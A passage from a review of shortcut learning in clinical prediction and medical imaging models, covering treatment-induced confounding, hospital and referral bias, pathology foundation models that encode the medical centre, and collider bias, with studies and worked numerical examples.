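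In this case, asthma leads to a treatment that prevents deaths, but is neither a treatment itself nor a confounder. The path runs from asthma through intensive care to survival, and it lasts only as long as hospitals keep admitting these patients. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model learns the 5% risk, and a test on old records confirms it. If the hospital then sends these patients home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them die. Using the model changes the deployment setting, and testing it on held-out old records can't reveal this in advance. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this the prediction paradox.

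Van Geloven and colleagues also describe a case that fits the strict meaning of confounding by indication. Researchers in New Zealand used the records of over 400,000 people to build PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, PREDICT gives a risk of 11%, compared with 8% if she doesn't take the medication. The drug is unlikely to cause the higher risk. They think the most likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, raised the risk and led doctors to prescribe the drug.

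The treatment was associated with a higher risk in one model, while a condition that leads to treatment was associated with a lower risk in the other. Both may predict accurately as long as care stays the same. But a doctor who used PREDICT to decide whether this woman should stop her medication would draw the wrong conclusion.

A model can learn the effects of treatment even if it leaves treatment out. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, doesn't account for statins that people started taking after the study began. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, some people may have a low predicted risk because patients like them went on to take statins. *From algorithms to action* (2022) gives an example where doctors who follow such a model withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most.

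The label a model learns to predict can also include treatment decisions. Some COVID-19 models predicted "death or intensive care" as a single outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that such a model gives a high risk both to patients who are close to death and to those doctors had prioritized for an intensive care bed. A hospital that used these scores to allocate beds would partly be repeating its earlier decisions.

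Most of this work on prognosis is reasoning about diagrams, with examples from existing models. It shows how a treatment policy can distort a prediction, but it rarely measures how many patients were harmed.

### Which other devices turn up

Many medical devices besides chest drains are visible on X-rays. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, searched for them with DiffChest, a model that can classify and generate chest X-rays. They had DiffChest alter an X-ray without a given disease until its own classifier classified it as showing the disease. If the classifier associated the disease with a device, the device could appear in the altered image. A radiologist listed what appeared, and three radiologists then looked for the same things in real X-rays.

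| Diagnosis | Treatment-related signs on the list | Real X-rays with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Heart insufficiency | ECG cables, enlarged heart | 24 of 30 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | ECG cables, sternal wires | 12 of 30 |
| Lung metastasis | ECG cables, port | 6 of 30 |
| Pneumothorax | Drainage tubes, sternal wires | 5 of 30 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | ECG cables, sternal wires, catheter | 4 of 30 |

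Someone with clinical knowledge could have predicted several of these. A port is an implanted access point for drugs such as chemotherapy, so it makes sense to find one in patients whose cancer has spread. Sternal wires hold the breastbone together after open-heart surgery. ECG cables are used for monitoring, and they probably indicate how ill a patient is more than which disease the patient has. A clinician would also expect drains on the list for pleural effusion, because doctors use them to remove fluid from around the lung, but they are not there.

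The figure for heart insufficiency may be too high, because an enlarged heart is a sign of heart disease, not a treatment. None of the counts has a comparison group. If ECG cables are just as common in patients without the disease, they do not help predict it. The counts also show only that the devices are present in the images, not how much the classifier relies on them.

### How often the forecast held

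In the drain studies, the forecast from the diagram was right for every model except CXR-CLIP, which could not recognise a pneumothorax. It held across several archives, both for networks trained on labels and for those trained on reports. But these studies all tested the same device, and later researchers knew to look for it because Oakden-Rayner had already found the problem by examining errors. The results show that the drain shortcut is common, but not how often a list of devices drawn up in advance would be right. For prognostic models, the diagram identifies features that may mislead, but predicting whether they raise or lower the risk also requires knowing how well the treatment works.

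The size of the effect varies much more than its direction. Pedersen and colleagues found a gap of only 0.028, though errors in the drain labels may have made it look smaller than it is. Drains are also more common in some archives than in others. Oakden-Rayner saw them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases from NIH-CXR14. DiffChest used X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive, and at most 5 of the 30 pneumothorax cases that the radiologists checked had a drain. If one in six patients with a pneumothorax has a drain, and 1% of other patients do, the absence of a drain multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by only 0.84. The untreated patient whose lungs alone would justify a score of 50% would then get 46% instead of 20%.

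## Do models learn where and why a patient was scanned?

A chest drain shows up in an image because doctors have already acted on a diagnosis. Doctors also make decisions that affect the image before there is a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects something serious may refer the patient to a specialist hospital or mark an X-ray order as urgent. If the patient is too ill to go to the radiology department, staff bring a portable machine to the bedside. Hospitals and departments own different scanners, and a patient lying in bed is positioned differently from one standing at a detector, so the pixels can reveal what the doctor decided.

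Two kinds of open path connect such traces to the disease. One is a chain, like the path to the drain. Pneumonia makes a patient severely ill, severely ill patients are X-rayed at the bedside, and bedside X-rays look different. The other goes through a common cause. When an elderly woman falls, the fall may break her hip, and it leads her doctor to order an urgent X-ray whether or not the hip is broken. The fall is then a confounder in the strict sense. Referral bias can arise through either path.

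Both imply that a model should give higher scores to images from places that receive sicker patients, and should do worse where location is no longer associated with the disease.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) tested this on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It partly relied on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right, but it didn't need them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions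 that Zech and colleagues examined pointed to the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

They then trained models to detect pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC of each model on new images.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

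The model trained on both hospitals scored very well on the pooled images, but most of its advantage came from rating Mount Sinai's patients as more likely to have pneumonia than the NIH's. Within each hospital, it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone, so the extra data had hardly improved its reading of lungs. A score based only on each hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the pooled images.

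The model's AUROC at Indiana, 0.815, was higher than its AUROC within either of the hospitals that supplied its training data, and higher than the single-hospital models achieved at Indiana. The fall from 0.931 makes the shortcut look more harmful than it was, because the 0.931 overstated how well the model did within each hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

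### Why pooling inflates the AUROC

In pooled data, the positive and negative cases that the AUROC compares can come from different hospitals. Suppose Hospital D and Hospital E each supply 1,000 images. At D, 10% of patients have the disease, and at E, 90% do. A score that reads only the site gives everyone at E a 1 and everyone at D a 0. The pool contains 1,000 positive cases, 900 of them from E, and 1,000 negative cases, 900 of them from D. For a random pair:

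- The positive case comes from E and the negative one from D with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the score ranks them correctly.
- The reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the score ranks them wrongly.
- Both come from the same hospital with probability 0.18. They tie, which counts half.

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which would look impressive in a paper. Within either hospital, however, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the score is useless to a doctor at D or E.

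This explains the inflated score but doesn't show whether the shortcut also makes a model worse at reading lungs. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split between hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on the pooled images and 0.683 at Indiana. Two milder imbalances gave results in between. Indiana had so few cases that the size of the harm is uncertain, but all four models trained on unbalanced sets did worse there than the model trained on the balanced set.

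Referral was only one reason the hospitals differed. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable images of inpatients, which fits the referral diagram. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the gap is what Jones and colleagues call an annotation disparity.

Comparing departments within Mount Sinai is a cleaner test. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. Yet predicting pneumonia from the department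 alone gives an AUROC of only 0.51, because the two rates are similar and more than 90% of the X-rays come from the wards. There is an open path and the network can detect the trace, but the trace fails the third of the four conditions for a harmful shortcut because using it would barely improve the predictions.

### Mammograms from two countries

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) found the same inflation in a breast cancer model trained on images from a US hospital and a UK archive. The model's AUROC was 0.945 on the pooled screening examinations, but 0.838 on the US ones and 0.892 on the UK ones. In this test set, 0.9% of the US examinations and 31.4% of the UK ones showed cancer, so a score based only on the country would have had an AUROC of about 0.88.

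This difference came from the choices of the people who assembled the data, not from doctors' referrals. The UK collection contains far more cancers than ordinary screening would find, so the path from country to cancer goes through those choices. Some early COVID-19 models are an extreme case of the same problem, since their positive and negative X-rays came from different datasets.

Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model, drawing cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries. The AUROC rose to 0.861 in the US and 0.918 in the UK, but the pooled AUROC fell to 0.920, so a developer who compared only the pooled figures would have kept the worse model.

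Referral does explain a second discrepancy in their results. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.903 on screening and diagnostic mammograms together, but 0.861 on screening and 0.862 on diagnostic examinations separately. Screening is a routine check, whereas a diagnostic mammogram usually follows a symptom or a suspicious finding. At the US hospital, 10.2% of diagnostic examinations showed cancer, about eleven times the rate in screening.

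When Tsue and colleagues left diagnostic examinations out of the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.882 on US screening examinations and fell to 0.809 on diagnostic ones. The rise is within the margin of error, since the test set had only 102 US screening cancers. But it is surprising that the screening AUROC did not visibly fall, because diagnostic examinations had supplied three-quarters of the US cancers in the training data.

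One shortcut that Tsue and colleagues found would have been hard to predict. Mammograms often carry view markers, which show the side and angle of the image. The researchers removed the breast from every image and trained a network on the markers alone. It predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.691 on the US data and 0.542 on the UK data. Cancer was about twice as common in US images without a marker (2.6%) as in those with one (1.2%), and the paper doesn't explain why. Someone drawing a causal diagram might have included the markers as a sign of which hospital took the image, but is unlikely to have expected a missing marker to be associated with cancer.

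### Hip fractures in matched patients

Hospitals differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of referral. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used a method from epidemiology to study 23,602 hip X-rays only from the Mount Sinai system, 779 of which showed a fracture. Their model predicted fracture from the image with an AUROC of 0.78. The same image features also predicted the scanner model almost perfectly and, with an AUROC of 0.79, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Hospital process records, such as the department, scanner and priority, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image.

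Badgeley and colleagues then matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with an image without a fracture, from a patient who was similar in certain respects. A model that recognises broken bones should do about equally well whichever comparison patients they choose.

| What the comparison patients were matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
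| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital process | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance. A developer who had checked only age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

Some models still perform well when the comparison patients are matched. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. This is some evidence against the objection that close matching makes the task unfairly hard because patients who arrive by the same route with the same complaint may have similar X-rays for other reasons. However, the Australian test was easier, because the data included fewer variables to match on.

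The Australian model was also much better equipped to detect fractures. It learned from about twice as many X-rays, and 12% of them showed a fracture, compared with 3% for Badgeley and colleagues, who had only 572 fracture images for training. One network located the hip joint, and a second examined it at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and condensed it to ten numbers before making predictions. They chose this simple design so they could compare many models quickly.

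A causal diagram of either hospital would have shown urgency and scanner as possible shortcuts. That prediction would have been right for the New York model but, judging by the test, wrong for the Australian one. The associations were stronger in New York, but the quality of the images and training data probably also mattered.

### Ink and rulers on skin

A photograph of a skin lesion can show that the doctor was suspicious of it. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before cutting it out, or lay a ruler beside it to record its size. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla and colleagues (2018) noticed that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph included a ruler.

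*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) measured the effect of ink on a commercial melanoma classifier, using images of the same 130 lesions with and without markings. The classifier correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles without ink, but only 46% with it. Because the lesions were the same, differences between patients can't explain the result, as they might in a comparison of hospitals. The error was also in the direction the diagram predicts, since signs of suspicion raised the score.

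### Do large pretrained models still contain the hospital?

The models discussed so far learned from labelled images for a particular task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses, and then train a small classifier on those features. Without labels, the foundation model can't learn an association between hospital and disease. But its training favours features that capture whatever varies between images, including the scanner. If the classifier is then trained on biased labels, it can use the hospital as a shortcut.

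The most evidence comes from pathology. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and their methods differ. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 small images from five medical centres and five types of cancer. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information those activations contain. For the model Phikon-v2, the probe identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

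De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the label most common among the images with the most similar features. When it chose the wrong cancer type with features from Phikon-v2, the most similar image of that wrong type came from the same centre as the misclassified image in more than 95% of cases. If the centre made no difference, this would happen in 20% of cases.

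Newer models still encode which centre an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 of them on images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and could identify the centre from the models' representations with 91% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was also 91% with a network trained on everyday photographs, so the centre's signature must be easy to find in the images. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for brain MRI models in its title.

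Radiology is similar. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) found that model features could identify which of 15 manufacturers made a chest X-ray machine with 86% accuracy, and which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from with 47% accuracy. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), the features of brain-scan models predicted the site better than the diagnosis.

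A network can still identify the source of an X-ray after the corners of the image are cropped out. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell which of four public archives a chest X-ray came from. Their best network was right 99% of the time when given only the heart and lungs, and 89% when given only the outlines of organs. The outlines can't contain the look of a scanner, so they may reflect differences in the patients or in how they were positioned.

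### Does the hospital change the diagnosis?

A probe can recover the hospital from a model's features even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the hospital. A classifier could also recognise tumours with at least 93% accuracy from the features of all 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested. In seven of these models, the centre signal was stronger: the features of a typical image were closer to those of different tissue from the same centre than to those of the same tissue from another centre.

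Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data in which the centre and the diagnosis increasingly coincided. The more the centre dominated a model's features, the more accuracy its classifier lost, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks. They also tested four whole-slide models on prostate biopsies from two centres. These models lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance, averaged over the strengths of the artificial association between centre and diagnosis. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 models on data from 34 centres and found that such weaknesses can cause major diagnostic errors. Correcting the stain colours or the features reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

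The experiments by Grisi and colleagues show what happens when the centre and the diagnosis coincide, but not how often they do in practice. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* ran a more ordinary test, comparing seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. The newer models were generally influenced more by biology than by staining or scanner. Even the best of them lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions, though adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss. This drop doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut, because an unfamiliar stain can make tumours harder to recognise even for a model that never used the hospital as a clue.

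Models do not seem to need the hospital's signature to perform well. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten pathology models further training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. Before this training, clusters of Phikon-v2's features partly matched the medical centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained a tumour. Afterwards, the clusters matched the presence of a tumour and not the centre, although the extra training had included none of those centres. All ten models also improved on average across 63 tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, from 54.9 to 56.6 points out of 100.

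### When the place is useful information

A defender of these models could argue that place and urgency are real evidence. A patient is more likely to have pneumonia on a ward where 41% of X-rays show it than in an emergency department where 33% do. As with the watermark at Hospitals A and B, using this information improves predictions as long as the workflow stays the same. Badgeley and colleagues got their best result, an AUROC of 0.91, by combining the image with all their data on the patient and the hospital process. They see no problem with a model using such information if it works on its own, as some have proposed for eye screening.

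The reply is weaker when a doctor uses the score alongside other information. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture and that a recent fall multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 11%. The model detects signs of the fall in the image, so its score is already 11%. A doctor who knows about the fall but thinks the score reflects only the bone multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 33%.

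Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting. When they combined the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but the AUROC would not show that a probability was three times too high, just as it did not at Hospital C.

The urgency of a scan reflects what the doctor already suspected, so a prediction based on urgency repeats that suspicion while appearing to be independent evidence. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays are often enough to predict the labels of later chest X-rays without the images. The X-ray models in that study did significantly worse among patients whose history already made the disease likely. A high overall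 AUROC can therefore come partly from separating patients whom a doctor could already distinguish using their records.

If urgency and department are worth using, developers can enter them as separate inputs instead of having the network infer them from the pixels. Badgeley and colleagues point out that such a model can show how much of its prediction comes from the image and how much from the other inputs, so a doctor can avoid counting the same fact twice. A hospital that buys new scanners or changes its referral rules would also know which part of the model to check.

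## Do models learn associations created by who was selected into the data?

In the pneumonia and hip fracture studies, doctors' decisions linked the place or urgency of a scan to the disease. Selection into a dataset can also link two things that are unrelated outside it. This happens when both affect who is included, making inclusion their common effect, or collider. A model trained on such data learns the association as it would any other.

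### Berkson's effect in numbers

Suppose a town has 10,000 people. Diseases A and B each affect 10% of them, independently, so 100 people have both. The local hospital's archive includes everyone with either disease and 5% of the rest, who came in for other reasons.

| | People in the town | People in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 900 | 900 |
| Only B | 900 | 900 |
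| Neither | 8,100 | 405 |

In the town, 10% of people have B, whether or not they have A. In the archive, 10% of people with A still have B, but 69% of people without A have it (900 of 1,305). Most patients without A are in the archive because they have B.

The reverse is also true, so A occurs in 10% of the archive's patients with B and in 69% of those without it. A model trained to detect A will therefore learn to treat signs of B as evidence against A. A score based only on the absence of B has an AUROC of 0.79 in the archive and 0.5 in the town.

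Correcting for prevalence doesn't solve the problem here, although it fixed the lungs-only model at Hospital C. Disease A affects 43% of the archive's patients and 10% of the town. Adjusting the odds for this difference lowers the model's estimate from 69% to 24% for people without B and from 10% to 1.6% for people with B. The correct figure in the town is 10% for both groups. The corrected model still overestimates the risk for people without B, and it now underestimates the risk for people with B by a factor of six.

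How strong the false association is, and which way it points, depends on the share of each group that enters the data:

odds ratio in the data = odds ratio in the population × (share of "both" × share of "neither") / (share of "only A" × share of "only B")

In the example this is 1 × (1 × 0.05) / (1 × 1) = 0.05, a strong negative association. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes negative associations as the typical result of studying hospital patients. But suppose the hospital admits 1% of healthy people, 2% of people with one disease and 20% of people with both. Then the odds ratio is (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.02) = 5, and patients with one disease are more likely to have the other. This could be why the associations for Sackett's two pairs of diseases moved in opposite directions. An analyst needs rough admission rates as well as the diagram to predict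 the sign of the association.

### Biopsies, admissions and tests

Selection does not always harm a classifier, and Castro and colleagues sort the kinds of selection by what they depend on. If selection depends only on the image, as when a researcher discards blurred scans, the correct prediction for any given image stays the same, but the mix of training images becomes unrepresentative. If it depends only on the disease, it changes the prevalence, which a developer can correct for. If it depends on both, or on causes of both, it creates a false association between image and disease.

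Skin images with biopsy results may not belong to the harmless kind, because dermatologists decide on a biopsy by listening to the patient as well as looking at the mole. Suppose a dermatologist takes a biopsy of every irregular mole, but of an ordinary-looking mole only if the patient says it has been changing. Suppose also that 1 in 100 ordinary-looking moles has been changing, and that 10% of those are melanomas, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Then about 0.2% of all ordinary-looking moles are melanomas, but 10% of those in the biopsy archive are, because the archive includes only the ordinary-looking moles that have been changing.

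If 5% of irregular moles are melanomas, a model trained on this archive will rate an ordinary-looking mole as more dangerous than an irregular one. That ranking is correct for the moles in the archive but badly wrong for someone photographing their own skin at home. Recording whether each mole had changed and giving the model that information would remove the problem in this example.

Hospital archives can have a similar flaw. *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions* (Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital that draws 90% of its lung cancer patients from the surrounding region, where 1% of lung cancers are carcinoids, a rare form. One of its doctors treats every carcinoid patient in the country. A lung cancer patient who comes to the hospital from outside the region therefore almost certainly has a carcinoid, even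 though the tumour is equally common everywhere. If these patients bring scans from their local hospitals, a model could learn to detect carcinoids from image differences caused by the scanners.

In COVID-19 data, testing often determined who was included. Suppose a clinic tests people who have a cough. Emphysema, a chronic lung disease, also causes coughing, so it could explain a tested patient's cough without the virus. A model trained on the clinic's X-rays would learn to treat signs of emphysema as evidence against COVID-19. The model's COVID-19 scores would then be too low for patients with emphysema if it were used on everyone admitted for surgery. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* argues that this kind of bias has major implications for many published studies of the disease and that researchers seldom address it.

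### Listening for COVID-19

The clearest evidence from naturally occurring selection comes from sound recordings. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers reporting evidence that COVID-19 could be detected from coughs and voices, 44 of them with performance above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study for the British government, in which 67,842 volunteers, 23,514 of whom had tested positive, recorded coughs, sharp breaths and a spoken sentence.

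Some volunteers came from a survey of randomly chosen people and others from the national testing service, where the vast majority had sought a test because they had symptoms. Infection and symptoms both influenced who joined, so enrolment is a collider in Coppock and colleagues' causal diagram.

Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 on a random test set. This fell to 0.619 on a test set that matched infected and uninfected volunteers on age, gender, symptoms and how they had been recruited. On a test set built to resemble the general population, the classifier got 0.733, while a model that used only a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details got 0.757. Most of what the classifier learned from the recordings was information the volunteers could have reported themselves.

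COVID-19 itself causes coughing, so this is not a pure case of Berkson's effect. Matching on symptoms also removes real information, so the fall to 0.619 overstates the effect of selection. The matched comparison tests whether a COVID-19 cough sounds different from other coughs, which is harder than screening. The fall from 0.846 to 0.733 is a better guide to what would happen outside the study.

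Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between symptoms and infection at 0.66 among the volunteers and 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. Much of that difference comes from the proportion of people infected. If 65% of infected people and 20% of others have symptoms, as in one of the populations they simulated, the correlation is 0.15 when 2% are infected and 0.45 when 35% are, as in the study. Selection on symptoms would be needed to explain only the remaining rise, from 0.45 to 0.66.

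### Coloured digits

Experiments on images have had to create the association artificially. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, start from the example of people who photograph their dogs in fields and their cats on sofas. Dogs also go indoors, but few photos of them there end up in the dataset, so a network can learn to tell the animals apart by the background.

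A network trained on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own background colour, got 0.00% right when the colours were changed in the test images. A network that used only colour would get about 10% right if the new colours were random, so the test colours probably never matched the digit. On ordinary white digits against black, the trained network got 10.6% right, about the same as guessing.

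Darlow and colleagues showed how this happens during training by marking the correct answer with a single pixel in the top row of each image. At first, the rest of the image influenced the network's parameter updates more than the marked pixels did. After about 230 training steps, the marked pixels had more influence. The finished network did no better than chance on normal test images.

Darlow and colleagues call this collider bias, and their causal diagram includes a selection step. But in their experiments, they assigned the colours by digit instead of filtering a larger collection. The results show what a network does with a perfect association, but they do not show that selection produces one. Selection would produce one only if it removed every exception, such as every photograph of a dog on a sofa. Even the hospital archive above contains exceptions, since 100 of its 1,000 patients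 with disease A also have B.

To remedy this, they altered the training images until a simple classifier could no longer predict the label, then trained a second network on the altered images. That network classified 98.8% of the recoloured digits correctly. The method assumes that the easiest feature to learn is the wrong one. If the easiest feature to learn in a set of scans were a large tumour, the method could weaken the evidence a doctor most wants the model to use.

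### A good prediction with the wrong treatment effect

A network can also create collider bias when nobody is missing from the data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed this by adding simulated treatments and survival times to real CT scans of lung nodules. In their simulation, fitter patients are more likely to get an aggressive treatment, and their immune systems keep tumours smaller. More aggressive tumours grow larger and shorten survival. Tumour size is therefore a common effect of the patient's fitness and the tumour's aggressiveness.

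If two patients have tumours of the same size and one patient is fitter, the fitter patient's tumour must be more aggressive, because it grew to that size against a stronger immune system. Fitter patients are also more likely to get the treatment. Among tumours of any given size, the treated ones tend to be more aggressive, so the treatment looks less effective than it is. Any network that reads tumour size from the scan compares patients with tumours of the same size, which has the same effect as selecting patients by tumour size.

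| Information used | Estimated treatment effect (true value 1) | Error in predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 1.02 | 2.74 |
| Treatment and the whole scan | 0.66 | 1.83 |
| Treatment and the scan without tumour size | 1.02 | 2.23 |

The network that used the whole scan predicted survival best but underestimated the treatment's effect by a third. As with PREDICT, the network would mislead a doctor who used it to choose a treatment, and its low prediction error would not reveal the problem.

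For the last row, van Amsterdam and colleagues trained one of the network's internal values to track tumour size, kept the others from encoding tumour size linearly, and left the first value out of the final estimate. This works only if someone already knows which feature is the collider and can measure it. The team chose the simplest diagram that would produce the problem, so the 0.66 shows that the bias can be large but doesn't measure its size in real lung cancer data.

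### Pronouns and dates

People choose what text to write and keep, so selection could also affect the language models trained on it. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and measured the probability they assigned to male and female pronouns in the blank. Both models assigned female pronouns a higher probability for more recent dates, with a correlation above 0.75, even though boys and girls were about equally common in every year. The probability of female pronouns was also higher for countries with greater gender equality.

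McMilin's explanation is that Wikipedia, which both models had trained on, mostly covers people who had the resources to become well known. Access to those resources depended on a person's gender and on when and where they lived. Date and gender are unrelated among people in general but are associated among people with a Wikipedia page.

As a check, McMilin replaced the date with the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had shared, and BERT's did not. Across forums ordered by their share of female commenters, RoBERTa's pronouns changed five to ten times as much as BERT's. This fits the selection explanation, though the two models differ in other ways, and some forum topics may really interest one gender more.

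The training data here are natural, but McMilin inferred the selection mechanism rather than observed it. Older writing often used "he" for people in general, which would produce a similar trend with dates even if writers had covered men and women equally.

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) examined when the association affects a model's predictions. It used sentences about a doctor, whose gender was unknown, and a man or woman. Each sentence made clear which of them the pronoun meant, because the model might otherwise be expected to rely on the word "man" or "woman". When the pronoun referred to the doctor, changing the date shifted RoBERTa-large's probability of a female pronoun by 14 to 20 percentage points. When it referred to the man or woman, the shift was at most 0.5 points.

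This matches the third condition for a harmful shortcut, that the trace adds something to the true sign. A simulation in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) had the same result. McMilin generated two independent causes and kept about 5% of the cases, selected for high combined values. The selection strongly changed the relation between input and label only when the input contained no real information about the label.

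A later version of that paper tested models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, from early 2024. Larger models showed the association about as strongly as smaller ones, across a thousandfold range of sizes. The later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and adjust it using human ratings, affected the association more than size did.

### Why is there no clear case from medical imaging?

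A PubMed search finds no failure of a medical imaging model that researchers have traced to naturally occurring collider bias, although one may have been reported elsewhere, such as in conference proceedings. Examples in the medical literature tend to be hypothetical or simulated. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes a hypothetical lung screening trial at a hospital in a student neighborhood. Few of the students qualify, so most participants travel from far away, and a patient's address appears to predict a high risk of lung cancer.

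*Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* used real brain scans but simulated the selection. The researchers began with older men who had the most damage to their white matter, then added other participants until the added group made up 10% of the data. In this set, the correlation between sex and the amount of damage was 0.84.

The mammography data that Tsue and colleagues used could count as a real case under a broad definition. An image's chance of being in the pooled data depended on the combination of its country and whether it showed cancer, and Castro and colleagues use curated benchmark datasets as their example of this kind of selection. But the people who assembled the data created the imbalance, and anyone could see it by counting the cancers in each country. An imbalance caused by admissions or biopsies would be much harder to notice.

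The main reason is that the people left out of the training data are usually missing from the test data too. In the town with diseases A and B, if a developer sets aside part of the archive for testing, the absence of B will predict A just as well in that part. The archive lacks the 7,695 healthy people who would show otherwise, because they never had a scan. Nobody knows the correct labels for the missing moles, because only a biopsy would have supplied them.

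Testing at another hospital may not help either. According to *Machine learning for medical imaging*, dataset bias can be revealed by training and testing across different sources and looking for a drop in performance. This exposes a model that relies on one hospital's watermark, because another hospital has a different one. But if the second hospital also admits people because they have A or B, the false association will appear there too, and the model will seem to have passed an independent test.

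Detecting this bias requires data collected without regard to the disease, or at least a test set reweighted to resemble the people who will use the model. Coppock and colleagues could detect it because they had recorded everyone's symptoms and knew roughly how common those symptoms were in the population. Few X-ray archives record why each patient came to the hospital, so the lack of a documented imaging case is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

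### When a correction creates the bias

Collider bias can also come from an attempt to remove confounding, if the variable that an analyst adjusts for is really a common effect.

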